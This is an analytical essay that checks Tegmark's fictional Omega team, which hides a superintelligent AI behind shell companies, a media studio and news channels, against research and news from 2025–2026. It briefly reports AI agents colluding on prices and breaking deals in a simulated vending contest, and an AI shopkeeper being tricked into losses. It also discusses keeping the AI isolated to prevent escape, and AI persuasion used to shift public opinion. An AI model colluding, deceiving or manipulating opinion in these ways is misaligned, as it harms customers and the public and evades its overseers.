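*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who might have been using AI privately. It then tracked how the two groups' work changed over the following months.

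Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes to a program), rose by about 40% with tools that complete code as a person types. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of finished versions they released by 30%.

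The researchers explain the difference with a model in which people still have to do some of the work at each stage. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while people at the next stage work as before. With the values that best fit their data on code completion, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The result is about 1.59 whether *A* is 10 or infinite, because people can handle only a limited amount. The model has five such steps between lines of code and released software. If we apply the formula five times, unlimited free code raises releases by only about 9%.

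Demirer and colleagues stress that the model is highly simplified. The newer agents also did better than it predicts, probably because they take over some of the later stages. Prometheus could take over all of them, so the formula sets no limit on what it could produce if the Omegas let it work alone. But the Omegas insist on understanding whatever leaves the building, which the model would count as a stage done by people, and nobody on the team can understand a large program by Prometheus.

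Customer demand is another limit. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions also didn't increase, even though the numbers of new apps and extensions had stopped falling or were growing.

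The researchers can't say whether the extra apps are worse or people just haven't found them. The difference matters for the Omegas because Prometheus could make better apps, but getting people to find them would be much harder, since people have limited time and attention.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output within a year, using records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in pull requests, bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for checking. The average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer, or 2.09 times as many.

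AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes among colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods found that starting to use AI raised output by an average of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice.

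The company was an unusually good place to look for large gains because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Its spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Each reviewer's load of pull requests about doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Programmers didn't undo a larger share of their changes, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues had no figures on what the extra code was worth, so we can't tell whether the company earned more from it.

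They found that AI raised output by about 44% in newer code and by about 12% in code from before 2022, though the smaller increase could have been chance. This difference favours a secret team like the Omegas, which would start from nothing and have no old code to maintain.

### Programming for clients

The Omegas could avoid searching for customers by taking programming jobs that clients have already offered to pay for. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,400 such jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients paid a total of $1 million. They range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 new feature. In some tasks, the AI writes the code, and automated tests check whether the finished program works for a user. In others, it chooses between several proposed solutions and succeeds if it picks the one that the project's original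 manager chose.

When OpenAI released the benchmark in February 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2% of the coding tasks, according to The Decoder. On the public half of the benchmark, which includes both kinds of task, it would have earned $208,050 out of $500,800. A year later, OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.3-Codex and reported a score of 81.4% on the public coding tasks. OpenAI had changed the tasks in July 2025 so that they no longer needed an internet connection. The two scores are therefore not strictly comparable, but the improvement is so large that the changes probably don't explain all of it.

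This is far better than the score of about 16% that AI achieved on the wider range of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Programming is easier to check automatically, and an AI can run its own code and correct it before handing it in.

The dollar figures are what clients paid human programmers for jobs those programmers had won, sometimes after discussions with the client, not income earned by an AI. A hidden team would have to find the jobs, win them and get paid under false names. It would also need a great many jobs. The Omegas supposedly earn $1 million a day from microwork, which is as much as all the jobs in SWE-Lancer are worth together.

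### AI systems in charge of a shop

Selling something also involves suppliers, prices and difficult customers. Anthropic tested whether its model Claude could handle these by putting a version nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, in 2025, Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a large loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. People still had to approve its purchases, stock the shelves and step in when it made bad decisions. It was about to agree to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance when an employee pointed out that a 1958 US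 law bans such contracts.

Anthropic also let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick the system. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 at the newspaper's office, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Anthropic suspects that Claudius makes many of its mistakes because it was trained to be helpful, which makes it too generous as a shopkeeper. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of Claude traded small items for staff. One user allowed a copy to buy something for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself.

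Newer models have mostly faced simulated customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an AI runs an imaginary vending business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The AI's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

In a competitive version from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on the same simulated street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Even if all of that were profit, it would come to about $31 a day. The models also emailed one another about fixing prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it.

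A vending machine can't earn much however well someone runs it, so these balances are weak evidence of what an AI could earn in a larger business. The mistakes are more useful evidence, because an AI that breaks a law nobody told it about, or agrees to fix prices with a rival, would be a serious danger to owners trying to avoid attention. The Omegas buy the advertising and recruit staff themselves because they don't trust Prometheus with those jobs. The results from these shops suggest that this would be wise even if there were no risk of escape.

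### Very small companies that use AI

A few real companies have come closer to the Omegas' plan. The Israeli programmer Maor Shlomo started Base44, which lets people create apps by describing them in ordinary language, as a project on his own in early 2025. About six months later, the website company Wix bought it for $80 million in cash. By then, Base44 had around 250,000 users and had made a $189,000 profit in May, after paying for the AI models it relied on.

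Base44 had eight employees when it was sold, although headlines called it a one-person company, and $25 million of the $80 million price was set aside to keep them. Its monthly profit was less than the Omegas supposedly make in five hours of microwork. Most of the price reflected what Wix hoped to earn from the business later, so Shlomo could collect it only because a buyer could inspect the company and knew who owned it.

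Soon after the sale, the security company Wiz found a flaw in Base44 that let outsiders get into customers' private apps. Wix fixed it within a day and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Similar scrutiny from outside security researchers might have been enough to expose the Omegas' secret.

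## Running a media studio on machine-made films

The Omegas rule out software and games, and instead open an online studio that sells animated films and series. Their website, marketing plan and press releases are ready before the launch weekend, so they only need something to show. On Sunday morning, Prometheus is still bad at making films. In the version Nautilus printed, it learns by watching them, taking about a minute for each two-hour film. After a few hundred, it can predict quite well what reviewers and different audiences will think, which lets it judge its own work.

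By that evening, it has made a comedy in the style of Disney's *Frozen*. Most of the day's $1 million profit from microwork goes on rendering, the computing that turns a digital scene into finished pictures. A 90-minute film made for $900,000 would cost $10,000 a minute. *Frozen* reportedly cost $150 million, or nearly $1.5 million a minute.

The site opens on Friday with three series, each with three 45-minute episodes. The six episodes that aren't free cost 49 cents each, or $2.94 in total. Prometheus then adds episodes every day and dozens of new series within a month, for every age group and in all the major languages.

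The characters' lips and hand gestures match the language they speak. Real technology can now do most of this. In 2025, American cinemas showed *Watch the Skies*, a Swedish film whose makers used AI to match the actors' mouth movements to English dialogue.

The Omegas stick to animation so that nobody asks who the actors are. This only partly works, because fans also want to know who voices animated characters. A series in a dozen languages would seem to need a dozen voice casts, but the Omegas would have no actors to offer for interviews.

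### How much people would have to watch

At $100 million a day and 49 cents an episode, the studio sells about 204 million episodes a day, or 153 million hours of viewing. Netflix members watched more than 140 million hours a day in 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. After three months, an unknown site would therefore have more daily viewing than Netflix had reached after ten years of streaming, even without counting the free episodes.

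Netflix has grown a great deal since. Its *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports more than 97 billion hours of viewing in six months, or about 536 million a day. The Omegas' studio would still be more than a quarter of that size. Netflix's most popular title, the film *War Machine*, had 147 million views in those six months, fewer than the number of episodes the Omegas sell every day.

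People also have limited time to watch. Netflix's total viewing rose by just 2%, or about 10 million hours a day, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Viewership in 2026* (2026). Most of the Omegas' 153 million hours would have to come from time people already spend on something else.

Tegmark writes that the site overtakes Netflix after two months, which fits his other numbers if he means revenue. If the site's revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $10 million a day to $100 million a day, it would be about $32 million a day at the halfway point. Netflix's 2017 revenue was about $11.7 billion, or $32 million a day. Measured by viewing time, the site would be about a third of Netflix's size at that point.

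The difference comes from the price. The Omegas charge about 65 cents an hour, while Netflix earned about 23 cents for each hour its members watched in 2017. Someone who bought one episode a day would pay $14.70 a month, more than the $10 or $11 Netflix charged Americans for its standard plan. The site is cheaper than its competitors, as Tegmark claims, only for people who don't watch much, and the plan relies on people who can't stop watching. Discounts on whole series would narrow the price gap.

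Very small payments are also expensive to collect. A common charge for online card payments in the United States is 30 cents plus 2.9%, which would take about 31 cents of each 49-cent sale. The Omegas would have to sell credit in larger amounts, as many apps do, or negotiate much better terms with the card companies.

### Doubling every 18 days

Revenue grows tenfold between the end of the first month and the end of the third, doubling about every 18 days. The first month is less far-fetched than the next two. *Pokémon Go* earned $206.5 million in its first month in 2016, according to Guinness World Records, or about $7 million a day. But the game had one of the world's best-known brands, and its income then levelled off and fell.

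Disney's streaming service, Disney+, had 10 million sign-ups by the end of its first day in November 2019 and about 50 million subscribers five months later. At the average of roughly $5.60 a month that Disney reported, those subscribers would have brought in about $9 million a day. Even with Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* in its catalogue, Disney+ took five months to reach the daily revenue that the Omegas reach after one month.

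Free products can grow much faster. ChatGPT had a million users after five days and, by a widely quoted estimate, 100 million after two months, so its audience doubled about every eight days. Viewers could arrive as quickly as Tegmark's story requires, but getting them to pay that quickly is much harder.

The closest real businesses to the Omegas' studio are apps for short dramas, or microdramas, which are phone serials with episodes of a few minutes that usually end on a cliffhanger. Many show the opening episodes free and charge for the rest. Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026) describes two apps specialising in AI-made dramas, VibeShort and StoryReel. Both opened in the first half of 2026 and were among the 15 highest-earning short-drama apps outside China within about six months. That is fast, but all the apps in that market were expected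 to earn a combined total of a little over $6 billion in 2026, or about $16 million a day.

### Cheap to make

Machine-made film has gone furthest in China's short dramas. According to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026), about 550,000 came out in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times as many as in all of 2025, and AI made more than 94% of them. The science fiction series *Guixu* reached 100 million views. One person with no formal film training made its 12 episodes, each about eight minutes long, for around $30,000.

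Ordinary productions cost far less. Il Giornale's *Popolari e sempre più visti* reports that five people can make 120 minutes of AI drama in about a week for roughly $2,200, or about $18 a minute. *Guixu* cost about $310 a minute. Tegmark's figure of $10,000 a minute now looks very cautious, although it is for films as good as Disney's, which nobody can yet make with AI at any price.

The best test so far is *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, China's first AI-generated feature film to get a normal cinema release, which opened on October 23, 2026. *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that it cost about $1.5 million and took around $180,000 in its first four days. Prometheus's first film cost only a little less to make. Cinemas had scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the first day, but only about 41,000 people went in four days. By November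 11, the film had taken only about $270,000.

Nearly 100 people spent more than two years on the "AI-generated" film, according to Centrum.cz's *Čína natočila první celovečerní film pomocí AI* (2026). They wrote the script, planned the shots and revised the whole film more than a hundred times. Viewers still complained about the digital characters' acting and an incoherent story. Prometheus does all this work alone in a day. Current systems can make images cheaply, but they don't have the ability the tale depends on.

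### Expensive to get watched

The Omegas can afford aggressive advertising because their films cost almost nothing to make. In a market where everyone's films cost almost nothing, that advantage disappears and studios compete for attention instead. Xinhua cites a rule of thumb from the research firm DataEye that an AI short drama breaks even at 50 million views. Only 1.3% reach that number. An executive quoted in Global Times' *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) put the share of hits of all kinds at about 0.5%.

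Low costs let a studio try many times. With a 1.3% chance of success each time, it would need an average of 77 attempts to get one profitable series. At $2,200 each, these would cost about $170,000, which the Omegas could easily afford. But each success would be small. If a $30,000 series breaks even at 50 million views, each view brings in about 0.06 cents. Even if promotion tripled the cost, a break-even view would bring in less than a fifth of a cent, compared with the Omegas' 49 cents.

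Outside China, short-drama companies spend more than half their revenue on marketing, according to The Straits Times' *Microdramas rake in US$20 billion as world gloms on to quick hits* (2026). About 75% of new titles on their apps in 2026 were AI-made, but most of the top-viewed ones still had real actors. The industry was on track for $20 billion in revenue worldwide that year, or about $55 million a day, while the Omegas earn nearly twice that daily amount from one website.

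A film with a very low budget can still be a hit. BGR's *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* compares the *Sanxingdui* film with *Niu Lai*, an animated film that reportedly cost $200 and made more than $10 million in China after people joked online about how bad it looked. A studio can't plan for that kind of luck, so *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, an AI series about modern soldiers in medieval China, is a better model. Its team of six could release 100 short episodes a week and adjust later ones to viewers' comments, and the series passed 4 billion views in under three months. The Omegas could do the same on a far larger scale, and Prometheus would learn from the results much faster than six people can.

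The Omegas also have the advantage of starting when nobody else can make films cheaply. In 2017, a site with dozens of excellent new series a month would have had no rival of its kind. The Chinese figures come from a market where thousands of teams have similar tools, so they show what would happen to the studio once its lead ended.

### Whether people can tell, and whether they mind

The best controlled evidence comes from writing and music rather than film. In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ChatGPT from poems by famous poets. The participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, people generally rated the AI poems higher, but they rated a poem lower when they were told it came from an AI.

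For music, Clubic's *Musique générée par IA* reports a blind test for the French streaming service Deezer in which 97% of people failed to distinguish AI songs from human ones. This may be less dramatic than it sounds, because if listeners had to label all three of three songs correctly, someone guessing at random would fail seven times out of eight.

People say they care whether music is AI-made, but many seem not to have noticed it in their own playlists. In Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026), 43% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-made song without listening. In a survey of 9,000 people, 74% of those who stream music thought they had no such songs in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer found at least one in the libraries of 57% of more than 53,000 subscribers who had just joined from other services.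 These subscribers weren't the people surveyed, so the two figures don't show how many people were wrong about their own playlists.

AI songs make up more than half of the new music uploaded to Deezer on some days but only 1% to 3% of plays. Up to 85% of those plays are fraudulent, according to Phonandroid's *Deezer récompensé pour sa lutte contre l'IA*, mostly from people using software to collect royalties. At that rate, real listeners playing AI songs would account for less than 0.5% of all plays. That share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI songs out of its recommendations.

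All of this favours a studio that hides how it makes its films, because viewers who like a series will probably keep watching as long as they believe people made it. It also makes exposure more dangerous, since the studio could lose part of its audience if the truth came out. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters in The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* that people who enjoy AI songs replay them as they would any other song but feel much less attached to the artists. That could be a problem for a studio that sells long series, because it needs viewers to get attached.

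### Films without an author

Tegmark doesn't mention copyright, but US law would not grant it to Prometheus's first film. The US Copyright Office registers only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that listed his AI as the author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The Copyright Office also says that prompts alone don't make someone the author of the result, although people can claim the parts they wrote, arranged or changed themselves.

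The team behind *Sanxingdui* could cite its human script and editing. The Omegas' film has neither, because Prometheus makes it without human guidance. Anyone who knew how the Omegas had made the film could legally copy it in the United States and sell it for less than 49 cents.

Secrecy therefore protects the studio's income as well as its owners. The Omegas could name invented people as the authors, but lying on a US copyright application is a crime. Suing a pirate would be even riskier, because the pirate's lawyers could demand drafts, contracts and testimony from the people who supposedly made the film. The studio might have to tolerate copying or hire real writers, whose scripts would at least be protected.

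### Labels on AI-made content

The European Union's AI Act began requiring disclosure of AI-made content on August 2, 2026. Companies that provide AI systems for generating pictures, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The law can also cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use what their AI produces.

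A separate rule requires a visible disclosure for deepfakes, meaning AI-made pictures, sound or video that people could mistake for real people, places or events. Obviously fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the viewer's enjoyment. An ordinary cartoon probably isn't a deepfake, so the Omegas' choice of animation would help them in a way Tegmark couldn't have foreseen. Their later series with semi-realistic human characters would be closer to counting as deepfakes.

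The hidden marking would still reveal that the films were machine-made, and leaving it out would break the law. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a studio earning $100 million a day, 3% is about $1.1 billion, or eleven days' revenue. The Omegas could easily pay that, but the investigation leading to the fine would expose them.

China is stricter about short dramas. Global Times' *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (2026) quotes an official as saying that AI dramas must carry a label and that platforms must check every stage of production. Xinhua adds that the rules call for approval before production and for records that officials can trace. A supplier whose production team is never available to meet would have trouble providing such records.

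Detection software is a less certain threat. Deezer's detector is trained to find the traces that well-known music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in a sound file, and the company claims it misses only about two AI songs in every thousand. A generator that nobody outside the team has seen might leave different traces, or none.

### News channels that lose money on purpose

The studio pays for the Omegas' move from making money to gaining influence. Within a year, they add free news channels worldwide that earn nothing. They hire reporters at high salaries and pay members of the public for stories. Many scoops credited to the public really come from Prometheus, which monitors the internet.

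The Omegas can afford to run a free news service. A tenth of the studio's income, about $3.65 billion a year, would pay for some 18,000 journalists at $200,000 each, including equipment and travel. Rival channels can't compete with a better-funded free service, and many of their owners sell.

Until about two years after Prometheus's launch, the channels concentrate on winning trust. In a divided country, each political side gets its own channel, and the channels appear to have different owners. Where governments censor the news, the channels comply and follow the internal slogan "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." They start trying to change opinions only after this period, first to soften old conflicts between countries and later to support the Omegas' political programme. Prometheus also plans sequences of educational videos, each of which shifts the viewer's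 opinion a little and makes them want to watch the next.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an AI could persuade people better than experts can. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

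The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in agreement compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
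| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from a contest among 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

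The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The Omegas could therefore use only true facts that favour their side and lose little persuasive power.

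The experiments give less support to the Omegas' choice of medium. Human writers have hours to fill a television script with facts, so the AI's speed gives it no obvious advantage there. A broadcast also can't answer each viewer's objections. To use the method that worked in the experiments, the Omegas would have to let a program written by Prometheus talk to millions of strangers, which would mean giving up much of Prometheus's isolation from the outside world.

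The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nor could they detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. One conversation lasted about 14 minutes, whereas the Omegas' viewers might watch every day for years. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated AI persuasion add up over years.

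The researchers point out that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, which supports the Omegas' decision to build a huge audience first. Fox News gives a rough idea of how much such an audience can affect elections. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added the channel by 2000 with towns where they hadn't. They estimated that it had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, enough to matter in an election that came down to 537 votes in Florida. The Omegas need landslides in country after country, so even with the most trusted journalists in the world, their channels would have to be many times as effective as Fox News was in its first four years.

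## Shell companies, hired staff and patents

The studio and its news channels need owners on paper other than the Omegas. The team starts hiring for its shell companies in the week before the site opens. In the version Nautilus printed, each new part of the business gets its own cover story.

| Part of the business | What outsiders or staff believe | What really happens |
|---|---|---|
| Media company | It buys most of its shows from independent producers in poor regions | Prometheus makes the shows |
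| Suppliers in Tiruchchirappalli (southern India) and Yakutsk (Siberia) | Their production team works elsewhere and isn't giving interviews | There is no production team, only marketing and office staff |
| Screenwriters around the world | The studio needs them to develop new series | They are mainly there as cover |
| "Green data centers" | They sell ordinary cloud computing, with sales handled remotely | They do the Omegas' computing |
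| Research laboratories | Colleagues at other sites wrote the reports they receive | Prometheus wrote them |
| Technology start-ups in many countries | They have nothing to do with one another | The Omegas control them all through intermediaries |

The network of subcontractors is so confusing that most employees assume somebody in another office does the creative work.

Tegmark chose Tiruchchirappalli and Yakutsk as places most journalists wouldn't visit. However, Tiruchchirappalli has about a million people and a national engineering institute, while Yakutsk has a lively film industry and is where the ride-hailing company inDrive started. A successful start-up in either city is believable, but local film-makers would soon wonder why they had never met anyone who worked there.

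Journalists sometimes check on companies by visiting their addresses. In 2019, *Financial Times* reporters visited companies in the Philippines that supposedly handled payments for Wirecard, a large German payments group. One address was the family home of a retired seaman, and another belonged to a bus company. Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against the reporters, and Wirecard survived until June 2020, when it admitted that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. The Omegas might also survive one article like this for a while, especially if they owned most other news channels.

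### A front company on the Moon

The conspirators in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* also hide behind a company. The novel is set in 2075 in a lunar penal colony of three million people, which ships grain to Earth. Mike, the colony's self-aware computer, calculates that the exports will lead to food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine. A computer technician called Mannie, a political agitator called Wyoming Knott and an elderly professor plan a revolution with Mike's help, although he gives them only one chance in seven of succeeding.

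The colony sends its grain to Earth with a giant electric catapult. The conspirators secretly build a second one through a front company called LuNoHoCo. When Earth's forces destroy the first catapult and knock out Mike, the rebels use the hidden one to keep bombarding Earth with rocks until its governments give in.

LuNoHoCo can hide its finances more easily than the Omegas' companies can, because Mike keeps the accounts of the Authority that runs the colony. Early in the novel he pays a janitor about ten quadrillion dollars as a joke. The same access lets him fund a revolution with the Authority's money and change the records that would reveal it. The Omegas won't give Prometheus access to other people's computers, so the team can't alter the records their companies leave in banks, tax offices and company registers.

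### Names on paper

Most shell companies are legal and unremarkable. A shell company becomes useful for hiding things when nobody can trace it to its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, regardless of who is named on its papers.

In December 2009, Thai forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok that was carrying 35 tons of weapons from North Korea to Iran. A company called SP Trading had hired the plane, and its only director was Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who had worked at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that set up companies for clients had paid her $15 for each document she signed, and she apparently knew nothing about the weapons. *Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) opens with her case and reports that investigators had never identified the people behind the shipment.

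The arrangement protected those people, but they lost their weapons, and SP Trading was of no further use to them. The Omegas need more than personal protection, because they want to keep running their companies after somebody starts asking questions.

### Asking 3,771 firms for an untraceable company

Under international rules, firms that set up companies must identify their customers. To test whether they do, Findley and colleagues invented customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 of these firms in 181 countries. Each email asked the firm to set up a confidential company. The researchers randomly varied details such as the customer's nationality and line of work to see whether firms took more care with suspicious customers.

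A firm followed the rules if it asked for a certified copy of a photo ID, such as a passport. Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that firms failed to do so in 48% of replies, including the 22% in which they asked for no identification at all.

Most firms never replied, so the share of all emails that led to an offer without identification was much lower. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives these results for the original experiment and a repeat ten years later.

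| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for a certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for a photo ID, but not a certified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10% |

If 8.7% of emails succeed, a customer has to send an average of about 11 (1/0.087) to get an offer of an untraceable company. The researchers call this number the Dodgy Shopping Count. In the first round, offshore financial centres, which have the worst reputation for secrecy, were the most careful, with a count of more than 25. The count was about 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

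Most American firms ignored the emails. Of the 660 that replied, 274 offered a company without asking for ID, 324 refused, and only 62 asked for any kind of ID.

The Omegas would probably have had an easier time than the average customer. Firms outside the United States were less likely to ask for proper identification when the customer claimed to be American. They were also less likely to ask when the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, although this didn't increase the number that offered their services without ID.

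The second round suggests that a decade of new rules hadn't helped. But the difference between the rounds is small, and the researchers had compiled a new list of firms, so the decline may not be real.

A studio that earns $100 million a day needs a bank as well as a company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, describe forming real shell companies and asking the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. According to the 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues, banks paid little attention to how risky a customer looked. But an employee answering an email about a new account sees far less than a bank that watches billions of dollars pass through the account.

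### Ownership rules in 2026

A 2021 US law required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. It exempted large businesses with staff and offices in the country, so it would probably have covered the shell companies around the Omegas' studio but not the studio itself.

In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every American company from reporting its beneficial owners to FinCEN. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on August 11, 2026 that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already supplied. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. An Omega shell company in Delaware would not now have to report its owners to FinCEN.

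Britain, by contrast, has tightened its identity checks. Its public company register, Companies House, used to accept almost anything people entered. One entry was for a Mr Jesus Christ, with Heaven as his country of residence. Since November 18, 2025, new directors and people with significant control over a company have had to prove who they are, and existing ones had a year to do so. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that 88.1% of companies had complied by November 11, 2026.

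The penalties so far are too small to worry a billionaire. The first three directors convicted under the UK's new identity rules were fined between £80 and £307. One of them had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions*. The government has also delayed identity checks on people who file documents for companies until at least November 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan*.

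An identity check would stop Mr Christ, but it might not have stopped Lu Zhang, who was a real person. It would at least have given investigators someone to interview, and if thousands of real people acted as fronts, any of them could talk.

The European Union opened its ownership registers to the public in 2018, but its Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that unlimited access violated owners' privacy. People now need a legitimate interest to see the records. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that the latest directive presumes journalists, campaigners and academics have such an interest if their work concerns money laundering or related crimes. A film critic who wanted to know who owned a studio in Yakutsk might not qualify. Estonia restricted its register to approved users on July 10, 2026, according to its e-Business Register's *Change in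 access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026*.

Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) describes a stricter EU regulation that will apply to companies and banks from July 2027. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or can impose important decisions on it, even without owning shares. Banks must understand a customer's whole ownership structure and compare what they learn with the official register. A foreign company will have to enter its owners in an EU register before it can become a bank's customer. The Omegas control their companies through intermediaries, and the second test for beneficial owners is meant to catch this kind of control.

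### Where the owners come to light

Weak registers don't make a large business invisible, because many other people have reasons to find out who owns it.

Banks see payments as well as paperwork. The studio supposedly pays its suppliers for films, but they make none, so the money must go elsewhere. Large payments to a company with a few marketing staff and no visible production are a familiar warning sign of money laundering. Payments to Yakutsk would have attracted even more attention since 2022, when Western governments cut major Russian banks off from much of the international payment system.

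Tax authorities look for the same mismatch. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million generally have to report their income, profits, taxes and staff numbers for each country. At $100 million a day, the studio would reach that amount in under ten days. Auditors should also check that major suppliers and bank balances exist, although Wirecard's auditors approved its accounts for years.

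Buying other companies, as the Omegas do with rival news networks, means disclosing more about who owns the buyer. In the United States, buyers generally have to notify the competition authorities before a purchase worth more than about $130 million and name the company at the top of their own group. Since August 2025, EU law has required news organisations to publish who owns them. In Europe, the Omegas would now have to lie to the public about who owned their channels for opposing political sides to pass them off as unconnected.

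Most of the start-ups in the tale stay private. Their stated reason is to keep shareholders from objecting to spending on community projects, but staying private also means they don't have to publish detailed accounts or name their largest shareholders.

The Omegas' most dangerous opponent in court could be their own employer. They build Prometheus at work, on the company's computers. The chief executive is in on the plan, but the company's other shareholders presumably aren't. Charles Guth, president of the sweet-shop chain Loft, did something similar in the 1930s when he used Loft's money and staff to build up Pepsi-Cola, largely for himself. In 1939, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that his Pepsi shares belonged to Loft. If the same reasoning applied to the Omegas, their whole empire might belong to their employer.

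One leak can expose thousands of companies. The Panama Papers, published in 2016, came from 11.5 million files belonging to one law firm, Mossack Fonseca, and covered about 214,000 offshore companies and trusts. The Omegas' "crack team of lawyers" would have to keep similar files.

### Scientists with invented colleagues

The Omegas won't build factories that Prometheus can control directly, so they hire leading scientists and engineers at several sites. Each group receives research reports written by Prometheus but believes they came from another site. Unlike the invented microworkers, these scientists and engineers are real people, and they test the ideas before building anything.

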